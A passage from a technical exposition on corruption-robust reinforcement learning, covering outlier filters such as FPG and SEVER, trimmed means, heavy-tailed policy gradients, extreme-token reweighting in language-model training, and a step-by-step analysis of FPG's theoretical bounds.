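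This can reverse a decision. In the push-off example, if the filter allows four times the honest variance, a false estimate of −106 passes and lowers the average for pushing off from 10 to 7.7, below the 8 for shuffling. If it allows only twice the honest variance, the lowest estimate that passes is about −57, and the average falls only to 8.7.

A tighter limit risks removing honest samples when their variance is higher than the operator assumed. Diakonikolas and colleagues think the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ dependence probably can't be improved without stronger assumptions about the honest data.

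### A fixed cut of the most extreme 2%

For 1% corruption, the neural-network version of FPG removes 0.5% of the original samples in each of four rounds, for a total of 2%. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked better in practice than the randomised threshold rule, though they give no figures for the comparison.

If honest gradients follow a Gaussian distribution, the most extreme 2% lie more than $2.33\sigma$ from the mean. False samples beyond that distance are removed, so if they make up 1% of the data, they can cause a bias of only about $0.023\sigma$, less than a quarter of what the doubling threshold allows. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes more generally that, for Gaussian data with known variance, the median's extra error is proportional to $\varepsilon$, not $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

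The fixed cut also removes valid extreme values when no data are corrupted. For Gaussian data, removing the 2% of values furthest from the current average raises the variance of the new average by about 13%, as much as losing one episode in nine would. The loss exceeds the 2% removed because the cut amplifies chance errors in the average. When the average is too high, a cut centred on it removes more low values than high ones, which raises the average further. Removing exactly 1% from each end avoids this and raises the variance by only 0.4%.

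The fixed cut also introduces bias when the data are skewed. The robot's estimated Q-values are skewed because a few runs last much longer than the rest. If the operator applies the four rounds to a very large uncorrupted batch, half push-offs and half shuffles, three rounds remove the longest push-off runs and the fourth removes the longest shuffling runs. The estimated value of pushing off falls from 10 to about 9.0, and that of shuffling falls from 8 to about 7.6. Pushing off still has the higher estimate, but the update raises its probability to 66% instead of 73%.

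In practice, removing uncorrupted samples can do little harm. Without an attack, FPG matched plain TRPO on all six simulated bodies, although every sample it removed was uncorrupted. Removing uncorrupted outliers can even help. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER and simpler filters on a drug-discovery dataset. With a small amount of corruption, all the filters had lower error than the unfiltered model had on the original data. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to the filters removing natural outliers.

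### When the rare success is the outlier

Those simulated bodies earn reward throughout an episode. Suppose instead that a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and that it succeeds in 1% of episodes. A batch of 1,000 episodes then contains about 10 successes. For simplicity, let each sample gradient be the episode's reward minus the average reward of 0.01, all along one direction. A success deviates by 0.99, which is about ten standard deviations. A 2% cut removes 20 episodes, including all 10 successes. The other 980 episodes all have a reward of 0, so the learner gets no information about how to reach the door, and the same thing happens in every later batch.

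The bias here is 0.01, or $0.1\sigma$, the largest value the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows. This bias is as large as the entire signal, so a bias that is small compared with $\sigma$ can stop learning.

A threshold rule keeps the successes if the operator's value for $\sigma$ includes the variance they cause. An operator who estimates $\sigma$ from a small early batch may miss this variance, because 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no success at all. The threshold must also change as the robot improves, because the variance of the rewards is $s(1-s)$ when the success rate is $s$. The variance exceeds a limit set at four times its initial value once the success rate passes about 4%. The filter then starts removing successes and can keep the robot from improving further.

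Another option is to compare successes only with other successes. Diakonikolas and colleagues did something similar in spam classification, scoring and removing spam and ordinary messages separately. Because an attacker could put all the false messages in the smaller class, they increased the removal rate in inverse proportion to that class's share of the data. Their formula removes 2.5% of each class per round for an agent with 20% successes, 1% corruption and two rounds. With 1% successes, it removes half of each class per round, so separate filtering doesn't help when real successes are as rare as false ones.

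*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives an example in which 10% of values are large and the rest are zero, and the large ones may be all genuine or all false. If the operator knows neither $\sigma$ nor the corrupted fraction, no estimator can be accurate in both cases. The operator would need outside evidence, such as the results of repeating some of the apparently successful episodes on a trusted machine.

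### Heavy tails without an adversary

The $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound assumes that honest gradients have a finite and reasonably stable variance. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) tested how far this holds for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO. Across eight simulated control tasks, extreme gradients became more common relative to a Gaussian distribution as training went on. On freshly collected data, negative advantages caused the heavy tails, while positive advantages stayed light-tailed.

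In those tasks, a filter that removes extreme gradients would therefore tend to remove episodes that went unusually badly, whereas in the door example it removes the ones that went well. Garg and colleagues found that limiting large negative advantages improved performance on five of the eight tasks, but they tuned the limit separately for each task. This is evidence that extreme uncorrupted samples can harm learning, but not that the same threshold would work for every task.

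Reusing old data makes the tails heavier. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch and weights each sample by a likelihood ratio, the action's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For actions drawn from a Gaussian, Garg and colleagues give a formula for how heavy the ratio's tail is. It implies that the ratio has infinite variance once the current policy's standard deviation is more than 41% above the collecting policy's, in which case the $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound gives no limit.

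Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved a bound that also covers such cases. They study the trimmed mean, which removes equal numbers of samples from both ends, and show that corruption adds an error of order

$$\nu_p\,\varepsilon^{(p-1)/p}, \qquad \nu_p = \bigl(\mathbb E|x-\mu|^p\bigr)^{1/p},$$

for any $p \ge 1$ with finite $\nu_p$. Setting $p = 2$ gives $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. At 1% corruption, the factor multiplying $\nu_p$ is 0.1 for $p=2$, 0.03 for $p=4$ and 0.22 for $p=1.5$. Up to a constant, no estimator of a single mean can do better, although this one needs to know $\varepsilon$.

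PPO already removes some samples through its clipping rule, which *RLAX* (2025) writes as a mask. A sample with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio rises above an upper limit, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below a lower limit. This restricts rare successes more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, an action with a probability of 0.1% stops contributing at 0.12%, whereas an action at 50% can reach 60%. The rule also misses some extreme gradients, because it doesn't clip samples with negative advantages and very high ratios. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) points out this gap and describes how a few such samples can dominate an update and cause training to collapse.

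### Extreme tokens in language-model training

Recent work on language models also removes or shrinks extreme samples, usually to stabilise training rather than to stop an attacker. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token counts as an action. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by multiplying its log-probability's deviation from average by that of its response's advantage. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the positive score was 11.5 at the most extreme 0.01% and 0.58 at the 20% mark. The method multiplies the advantage of a token with score $c$ by a weight of $\exp(-c^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and then rescales the weights to average 1. Before rescaling, a token keeps 61% of its advantage if its score is one standard deviation and 1% if its score is three.

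The reweighting raised the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 52.6 with ordinary GRPO to 55.3. About three quarters of the gain comes from four more correct answers on a 40-question benchmark, and the score on a 30-question benchmark fell by one answer. The results from longer training are more convincing. Between steps 100 and 200, accuracy on a 500-question benchmark fell from 85.0% to 79.8% with GRPO, but only from 87.0% to 86.4% with the reweighting.

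The most extreme tokens aren't always the harmful ones. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies tokens that have become much less probable since the model wrote them, in responses with negative advantages. These tokens gave early warning of a collapse, but it was removing the tokens after them that prevented it, not removing the warning tokens themselves. Their low probability ratios already made their updates small, while later tokens still got large updates even though the current model would rarely reach that point in the text. A filter that removes isolated time steps could similarly leave the harmful part of an episode in the data.

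*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open language model, describes removing whole responses that have negative advantages and have become highly unlikely under the current model, and reports more stable training in some settings. *TTPO* (2026) does almost the opposite within failed responses, keeping only the half of the tokens that look most anomalous because they are the most likely causes of the error. None of these results measures protection against falsified data, but they show that a sample's extremeness doesn't determine whether removing it helps.

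### Setting the cut when ε is unknown

Underestimating $\varepsilon$ usually does more harm than overestimating it when rewards are frequent and false values can be very large. Suppose 2 of 100 push-offs have false estimates of −640 and the 98 uncorrupted ones average 10. Removing only one of the false estimates leaves an average of 3.4, which puts pushing off below shuffling. Removing both, along with the two highest uncorrupted estimates, leaves an average of about 9.2, which is 0.8 too low.

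When successes are rare and rewards lie between 0 and 1, removing too much data becomes the greater risk. A missed false reward does limited harm, but a cut that is slightly too large can remove every success. A larger cut also doesn't help if the scores fail to identify the false samples. At 10% corruption, a filter that removes 20% of the data but misses every false sample raises their share to 12.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that, for this reason, most of the simpler filters they tested performed worse than no filter.

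*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the operator can often estimate a reasonable upper limit on the corrupted share from past data. If a reliable check of 300 randomly chosen episodes finds no corrupted ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the corrupted share was below 1%. The check doesn't cover corruption by an attacker who arrives later.

The cut also needs a margin because the number of false episodes varies by chance from batch to batch. If each episode has a 1% chance of being false, about 8% of batches of 100 contain at least three false episodes, more than a 2% cut can remove. Fewer than 0.2% of batches of 1,000 contain more than 20, the number that a 2% cut removes. Oliveira and colleagues add a margin by removing $\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor + \lceil\log(4/\alpha)\rceil$ samples from each end, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired confidence.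 For 95% confidence and 1% corruption, this removes 3% of a batch of 1,000 in total, but 12% of a batch of 100.

If the operator knows $\sigma$ but has no good estimate of $\varepsilon$, a method from Jain and colleagues can select the corruption level to assume. The operator runs the estimator at several assumed levels $\beta$, for example 16%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Each level has a theoretical error limit $f(\beta)$, which holds if the true level is at most $\beta$. The operator then picks the smallest $\beta$ whose estimate differs from the estimate at every larger level $\beta'$ by no more than $f(\beta)+f(\beta')$. The error of the chosen estimate is at most three times the limit for the true level, or slightly more if the true level falls between two listed values.

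In the example with two false push-offs in 100, $\sigma$ is about 9.5. Taking $f(\beta) = \sigma\sqrt\beta$ gives limits of 1.3 at 2% and 0.95 at 1%. The estimates, about 10 with a 2% cut and 3.4 with a 1% cut, differ by 6.6. This is far more than the combined limit of 2.3, so the operator rejects 1% and chooses 2%. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) uses a similar technique, Lepskii's method, for a more restricted kind of corruption. Jain and colleagues leave its use in regression and gradient descent as an open question, so it has no established guarantee for FPG. It would also multiply the computation needed for filtering by the number of levels tried.

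The threshold rule avoids choosing $\varepsilon$, so the FPG theorem doesn't require it, but the theorem does require a limit on the honest variance. An operator with some trusted machines can measure that variance directly, but has to repeat the measurement as the policy changes. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found that gradient noise grew in proportion to the gradient when a small language model was trained to predict text. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, a limit measured early in training could soon be wrong.

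### Signs of a wrong cut in the logs

A fixed cut always removes the same share of samples, so the share removed is informative only with a threshold rule. A threshold rule always brings the variance below its limit, so the variance after filtering is more informative with a fixed cut. With either rule, the operator should also log the recorded returns of the removed episodes.

| Logged quantity | Sign of removing too little | Sign of removing too much |
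|---|---|---|
| Share removed, with a threshold rule | Well below the share that checks find to be false | Well above that share in update after update |
| Return of removed episodes | Extreme, with similar values among the episodes kept | Within the normal range, or mostly genuine successes |
| Variance after filtering, with a fixed cut | Well above the variance of trusted episodes | Well below the variance of trusted episodes |

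A filter can greatly reduce variance by removing either false or genuine data. In the push-off example, removing the false estimate of −640 cuts the variance of the push-off estimates by about 99%. In the door example, removing the 10 real successes cuts the variance of the rewards to zero. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to check whether any removed episodes are genuine.

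## The conditions under which filtering provably helps

Some corrupted data look exactly like clean data from a slightly different environment. No filter can remove them, whatever its threshold, and this limits how well any learner can perform.

### Two environments no learner can tell apart

Zhang and colleagues prove the limit with an environment of three states. The agent starts in the first state and chooses between two actions. It then moves permanently to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives 0. One action leads to each of these states half the time. The other leads to the good state with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in one version of the environment and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ these probabilities are 49.5% and 50.5%. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the good state gives a discounted return of 100, so choosing the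 wrong action lowers the expected return by $0.005 \times 100 = 0.5$. In general the loss is $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, ignoring one step of discounting.

Suppose the gamble is the worse action. Each time it ends in the bad state, the adversary reports the good state instead with probability about 2%, and falsifies the rest of the episode to match. This changes 1% of the gambles, and the gamble's reported outcomes now have exactly the same distribution as in the other version. The number of falsified episodes varies by chance, but it stays within the adversary's budget with probability at least 1/2.

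Let $q$ be the probability that the learner chooses the gamble when it sees data of this kind. If the gamble is the better action and the data are uncorrupted, the learner fails with probability $1-q$. If the gamble is worse and the adversary disguises it, the learner fails with probability at least $q-\tfrac12$, even if it always succeeds when the adversary runs out of budget. Whatever $q$ is, one of these two numbers is at least 1/4. More episodes don't help, because the two sources of data have the same distribution. The adversary never reports a reward outside the range of uncorrupted rewards, so the limit holds for bounded corruption too.

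As in the clipping example, an adversary can erase rare large rewards undetectably. FPG's theory allows such rewards, and they raise the minimum loss that any learner must risk. In a one-step example, the safe action gives a reward of 0.5. The gamble gives 0.45, and in one version of the environment it also gives a bonus of 10 in 1% of episodes. Its average reward is then 0.55 with the bonus and 0.45 without, and the variance is at most about 1. An adversary who erases every bonus corrupts only 1% of the gambles, but the learner then risks losing 0.05 whichever action it chooses. This is ten times the 0.005 that the three-state formula gives for a single step. For general $\varepsilon$ and a reward variance of $\sigma^2$, a bonus of $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ produces a loss of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/2$. When uncorrupted rewards can be this heavy-tailed, no learner can guarantee a gap of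 smaller order than $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

### What FPG guarantees

FPG's own guarantee, Theorem 5.1, is weaker than either limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zhang and colleagues bound the expected optimality gap by the larger of the accepted clean-data gap $\alpha$ and

$$\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,(W^2+\sigma W)}{(1-\gamma)^4}\right)^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the false rewards, which can be any size, or on the number of features $d$, which only affects how many episodes the learner needs. The guarantee requires five assumptions.

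The Q-values of every policy must be linear in the features. The errors of an uncorrupted regression then average to zero, leaving noise and falsified data as the only sources of error. Linearity holds without approximation error if the environment has finitely many states and each state–action pair has its own feature. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, $W$ must be at least as large as the largest Q-value, which can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

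The number of actions must be finite. The bound controls the error averaged over all actions, but the best policy may always take the action whose value the regression estimates least accurately. The squared error for that action can be $|\mathcal A|$ times the average. For motor torques, which vary continuously, $|\mathcal A|$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

Rewards must have bounded variance, because otherwise a filter has no honest spread to compare the data with. The random stopping in the Q-value estimates adds its own noise. The variance of one estimate is at most

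$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma},$$

and the first term remains even when the rewards themselves have no noise. At $\gamma=0.995$ it allows a standard deviation of almost 200, which is also the largest value any policy can have.

The starting distribution must cover the states the best policy visits, and $\kappa$ measures how far it falls short. It is the largest ratio, over all weight vectors $w$, of the average of $(w^\top\phi)^2$ over the states the best policy visits, with actions drawn uniformly, to its average over the starting distribution. If each state–action pair has its own feature, $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of a pair's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. If a pair has probability 10% under the first and 0.1% under the second, $\kappa$ is at least 100, and the bound is at least ten times what it would be with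 perfect coverage.

Finally, the corrupted fraction in an update must lie below SEVER's breakdown point $c$. Zhang and colleagues give no value for $c$. Their proof counts some uncorrupted outliers as corrupted and requires the total to be at most 1/16 of the batch, so $c$ can't be above 6.25%.

The simulated bodies in the FPG experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions on linearity, actions and starting states. Good results there are evidence that the filter works, but they don't test the theorem.

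### From false episodes to wrong Q-values

The proof starts with one update in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $M$ episodes are corrupted. SEVER uses the threshold rule here, drawing each cut-off uniformly between zero and the highest score.

Even when honest samples have bounded variance, a few can be extreme enough to distort the spread of the whole batch. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a 2020 theorem by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, which guarantees that, with high probability, setting aside a small share of the honest samples leaves a *stable* subset. Let $\sigma_g$ be the limit on the standard deviation of honest gradients in any direction. The subset's average gradient is within about $\sigma_g\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true one, plus a sampling error that shrinks as $M$ grows, and its spread is of order $\sigma_g^2$. Both properties still hold after any further small share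 is removed. The learner doesn't have to find this subset, since the argument only requires that it exist. Every sample outside it counts as bad from here on.

The printed argument is missing a step. Gradients depend on $w$, which SEVER fits to the data, so the proof needs a single subset that is stable for every $w$. The 2020 theorem covers only one $w$ at a time. The gap looks fixable. An honest gradient is $-2e\phi$, where $e$ is the noise in the Q-value estimate, plus $2\phi\phi^\top(w-w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the correct weight vector. The noise term doesn't involve $w$, so it can determine the subset. Removing a few samples can't shift the other term much, because $\phi$ has length at most 1.

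The proof then shows that each pass removes, in expectation, at least as many bad samples as good ones. Because the cut-off is drawn uniformly at random, a sample's chance of removal is proportional to its score. The expected number of samples removed from each group is therefore proportional to that group's total score. The filter acts only when the average score is above about four times the honest limit. Good samples can't contribute more than half of a total that large, so at least half must come from bad ones.

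Suppose that 95 of 100 samples are honest with a variance of 1, and that the five false ones are all at the same point. The average score reaches 4 when the false samples are about eight standard deviations from the honest mean. The false samples then account for 290 of the total score of 400, and the honest samples for the other 110. A filtering pass at that point removes, in expectation, 2.6 times as many false samples as honest ones.

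The number of bad samples still in the data plus the number of good samples already removed starts at no more than $\varepsilon M$ and never rises in expectation. A non-negative quantity that never rises in expectation has probability at most $p$ of ever reaching $1/p$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-p$, the filter removes no more than $\varepsilon M/p$ good samples.

When the filter stops, the average of the remaining gradients has three sources of error: sampling error in the stable subset, good samples that the filter removed, and bad samples that it missed. The missed samples can shift the average only by a limited amount because the spread of the remaining gradients is now below the threshold. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for removed good samples bounds the errors from both removed and missed samples by order $\sigma_g\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$.

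Since $w$ minimises the loss on the surviving data, their average gradient at $w$ is zero, unless $w$ has reached the cap $W$ and the loss would fall only outside it. Within the cap, the true loss can therefore slope downhill from $w$ by at most order $\sigma_g\sqrt\varepsilon$. As in the proof for plain NPG, the excess error is at most this slope times $2W$, but the slope is now of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

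SEVER's original analysis gave a success probability of 9/10, which isn't enough for a learner that runs hundreds of updates and could fail in a tenth of them. Zhang and colleagues let $p$ vary and bound the average error instead. With probability up to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ the filter removes too much for the argument to apply, and in that case they use the cap: the two weight vectors both have length at most $W$, so the squared error can't exceed $4W^2$. The result for one update is

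$$\text{mean squared error of the Q-values}\;\lesssim\;\Bigl(W^2+\frac{\sigma W}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)\left(\sqrt\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt{d\log d}+\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}}{\sqrt M}+\tau\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that no stable subset exists. With many episodes and a small $\tau$, only $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is left.

### From wrong Q-values to a worse policy

A regret lemma turns these errors into an optimality gap. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour proved the original version in 2009, and Agarwal and colleagues later extended it to NPG. Write $e_t$ for the mean squared Q-value error in update $t$. Over $T$ updates,

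$$\text{average gap}\;\le\;\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}\;+\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{4\,|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,e_t}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

The term with $\log|\mathcal A|$ is the error from learning gradually. NPG applies the multiplicative-weights rule in every state, and the average loss of that rule falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The sum is the error from giving the rule wrong payoffs. An error in the advantages can be multiplied by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, because it can recur at every step. Moving from the starting distribution to the best policy's states contributes a factor of $\kappa$, and moving from average actions to the best policy's actions contributes a factor of $|\mathcal A|$. Another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because only a share $1-\gamma$ of the training samples come straight from the starting distribution, while the rest come from states reached by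 following the current policy.

The square root converts a squared error into an error. With $e_t$ of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, it gives a gap of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

Updates above the breakdown point need separate treatment, because the filter gives no guarantee there. If each of them contains more than a fraction $c$ of false episodes, a budget of $\varepsilon$ over the whole of training pays for at most $\varepsilon T/c$ of them. In each one $e_t$ is still at most $4W^2$, so together they add no more than

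$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c}\cdot 4W\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

to the average gap. (The printed proof has $4W^2\varepsilon/c$ here, without the lemma's other factors.) This is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ it disappears beside the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ term. It isn't negligible at practical levels, though. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $c=1/16$, the adversary can push up to 160 of 1,000 updates past the breakdown point.

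Because the lemma bounds an average, the theorem covers a policy drawn at random from all $T$ updates, not the last one. An adversary who saves his budget and falsifies every episode in the last ten of 1,000 updates can ruin the final policy. A random draw picks one of those ten policies only 1% of the time, but an operator who deploys the final policy doesn't have this protection.

### Why the gap is a fourth root

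The proof loses accuracy in the regression step. A slope of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ produces a squared error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, although for a squared loss one might expect the error to scale with the square of the slope, which is of order $\varepsilon$.

Whether that happens depends on how the features are spread. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ (loosely, the feature covariance) and $\Delta = w-w^*$ the error in the weights. The squared Q-value error is $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta$, and the slope is $g = 2\Sigma\Delta$. If the features vary by at least $\xi$ in every direction, meaning that every eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at least $\xi$, then

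$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta=\tfrac14\,g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|^2}{4\xi},$$

which is of order $\varepsilon/\xi$. The gap would then be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

FPG's assumptions include no such $\xi$. In a direction that the features hardly cover, the loss is almost flat, so the slope can be small even when the weight error is as large as the cap allows. The worst case is a direction with $\xi = \|g\|/(4W)$, where $\Delta$ can have length $2W$ and the squared error is $W\|g\|$, which is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Directions with less variation matter less because weight errors in them have little effect on the Q-values.

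In the push-off example, each action accounts for half of the samples, so $\xi = 0.5$. Shuffles become rarer as the policy learns to prefer pushing off. But if training episodes start with each action equally often and $\gamma=0.9$, each action keeps at least a 5% share of the samples, so $\xi$ stays at or above 0.05. A bound of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is plausible in that case.

The improvement shrinks as the number of features grows. Feature vectors of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions can't have variance above $1/d$ in every direction, so the squared error would be of order $d\varepsilon$. Ignoring other constants, this is smaller than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ only if $d$ is below $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 10 at 1% corruption. The proof would also need a tighter bound for the case where the filter fails, because the current $4W^2\sqrt\varepsilon$ term for that case would by itself keep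 the squared error at order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

### The bound in numbers

The FPG experiments use $\gamma=0.995$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. No policy can then be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)=200$, assuming the theory's reward scale, so a bound above 200 is empty. Set $|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,(W^2+\sigma W)$ to 1, which is far more favourable than a real problem is likely to be. The corruption term becomes $40{,}000\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At 1% corruption this is about 12,600, or 63 times the largest possible gap. It drops below 200 only if

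$$\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)^4\approx 6\times10^{-10},$$

which is one false episode in 1.6 billion.

Shorter horizons raise the limit on the corrupted fraction to $10^{-8}$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $10^{-4}$ at $\gamma=0.9$, which is still too low. A more realistic $W$ makes the limit much lower. If Q-values can reach 200, $W$ must be at least 200, and the corrupted fraction would have to be below about $4\times10^{-15}$, even with the slightly sharper form of the bound in the proof and with $\sigma$, $\kappa$ and $|\mathcal A|$ at 1. These figures omit the hidden constants and logarithms.

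At 1% corruption, the three-state lower bound is 1, so according to the theory the best guarantee any learner could have is between 1 and 200.

The number of episodes required is just as impractical. It grows as $1/\alpha^6$, so halving the accepted gap $\alpha$ requires 64 times as many episodes. It also grows at least as fast as $1/(1-\gamma)^8$, so moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies it by at least a hundred million.

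The theorem is useful for the form of its corruption term. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, this term stays the same even if the adversary multiplies the false rewards by a thousand, and it shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Plain NPG has neither property when false rewards are unbounded. If false rewards stay within the range of honest ones, plain NPG has the better rate, so there is no theoretical reason to filter.

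The fourth root also shrinks slowly as the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ falls. Halving the corruption term requires cutting $\varepsilon$ to a sixteenth of its value, whereas a quarter would be enough under a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound.

### Whether the operator has to know ε

Zhang and colleagues state that FPG's settings don't depend on $\varepsilon$. But Lemma D.3, the part of the proof that limits how much the filter removes, uses a threshold that contains it. The threshold is $4(a^2+b)\,\sigma_g^2$, where, up to constants,

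$$a=\sqrt{\frac{d\log d}{M}}+\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{M}},\qquad b=1+\frac{d\log d}{\log(1/\tau)+M\varepsilon}.$$

For most values of $\varepsilon$, this makes no difference. Below the breakdown point, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4, and the rest of $a$ is small in a large batch. Once $M\varepsilon$ is also well above $d\log d$, $b$ is close to 1, and a fixed multiple of $\sigma_g^2$ works for all such $\varepsilon$.

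However, when $\varepsilon$ is very small, $b$ can grow to about $d\log d/\log(1/\tau)$. The operator can avoid this by treating the corrupted fraction as at least $d\log d/M$, since an adversary who may corrupt that many episodes may also corrupt fewer. The overestimate adds an error of order $\sqrt{d\log d/M}$, which the bound already includes as sampling error. So the claim holds, although the published proof omits this step.

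The operator does need $\sigma_g$, and its theoretical value can be too large to be useful. That value is $2\sqrt v+2\|w-w^*\|$, where $v$ is the limit on the variance of a Q-value estimate. Nobody knows $w^*$ in advance, so the operator has to allow for a distance of $2W$. In the push-off example, with $v=90$ and $W=13$, $\sigma_g$ is about 71 and the threshold is at least 20,000. The batch with the false estimate of −640 has an average outlier score of about 16,700, so the filter would leave the false episode in and the update would go the wrong way.

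Setting the threshold at four times the variance measured on trusted episodes would remove it, but the operator would then be relying on that measurement rather than on the theorem's limit.

### When the starting states don't cover the task

If no good starting distribution is available, the learner has to build one. Zhang and colleagues adapt Policy Cover–Policy Gradient (PC-PG), an exploration method that Agarwal, Henaff, Kakade and Sun introduced in 2020. PC-PG works in rounds and keeps the policies from all earlier rounds, called the policy cover. In each round it estimates which feature directions these policies have visited and adds a reward bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for state–action pairs in directions they have rarely visited. It then runs NPG on samples drawn from the state–action pairs that the cover visits, and adds the new policy to the cover. The robust version uses SEVER to solve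 the regressions in NPG.

The guarantee for this version is a gap of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$, and its settings do depend on $\varepsilon$. The exponent comes from a trade-off, because more rounds improve exploration but give the adversary more opportunities. PC-PG needs on the order of $d/\alpha^3$ rounds to reach a gap of $\alpha$ on clean data. False episodes distort its estimate of what the cover has visited, and the resulting harm grows with the square of the number of rounds, as $d^2\varepsilon/\alpha^6$. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\varepsilon/\alpha^6$ gives $\alpha=\varepsilon^{1/7}$.

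At 1% corruption, $\varepsilon^{1/7}$ is 0.52, and halving it requires reducing corruption by a factor of 128. Zhang and colleagues remark that the bound becomes vacuous once $d$ reaches the order of $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, which is about 22 features at 1% corruption. Their formula gives a lower threshold, because $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ reaches 1 at $d=\varepsilon^{-1/14}$, or about 1.4, if we ignore constants and factors of $1-\gamma$.

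The factor $d^2$ comes from exploring every direction, including those the best policy never uses. With feature vectors of length at most 1, a distribution that covers all $d$ directions evenly has a $\kappa$ of order $d$. Avoiding this would require a learner that gradually finds the states the best policy visits, which Zhang and colleagues leave as an open problem.

The proof also requires false rewards to stay between 0 and 1, although the algorithm does not, because the proof uses the regression bound for plain least squares. Substituting SEVER's bound adds a term of order $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon^{5/28}$. This is smaller than $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ for small $\varepsilon$, so the same rate probably holds for unbounded rewards.

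### What later guarantees assume

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues listed the gap between $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon$ as an open question. Later work on other kinds of learners has reached $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and in one case almost $\varepsilon$, by assuming lighter-tailed data, better coverage or a weaker adversary.

Light tails are the main advantage in Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In performative reinforcement learning, the environment changes in response to the policy, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. The learner repeatedly deploys a policy, collects data and retrains until the policy is the best one for the environment it has produced. Such a policy is called performatively stable, but it needn't be optimal, because a different policy might have produced a better environment.

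The learner retrains by taking gradient steps on a minimax problem, and uses a robust average to protect the gradient that contains the rewards. For each coordinate, it takes the median of the sample gradients, keeps the $1-\varepsilon$ share of values closest to the median, and averages them. The learner must be given $\varepsilon$, and fewer than half of the samples in each batch can be corrupted. Uncorrupted rewards are bounded in this setting, so no uncorrupted value is very far from the median. The gradient error is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon$, whereas FPG's is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

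The final distance from a stable policy is still of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus terms that don't depend on $\varepsilon$. The gradient error bounds how far the objective is from its best value, and near the solution the objective changes with the square of the distance. The bound also grows as the number of state–action pairs increases and as the least visited pair becomes rarer. In a simulation on an 8-by-8 grid with 1% corruption, Pollatos and colleagues found that retraining with plain averages oscillated more as they increased the false rewards, while the robust version hardly changed.

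Coverage explains the difference between two results in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026). The learner receives a fixed dataset of pairs of episodes, labelled with the episode each agent prefers, and an adversary may rewrite a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the dataset. The paper measures success by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

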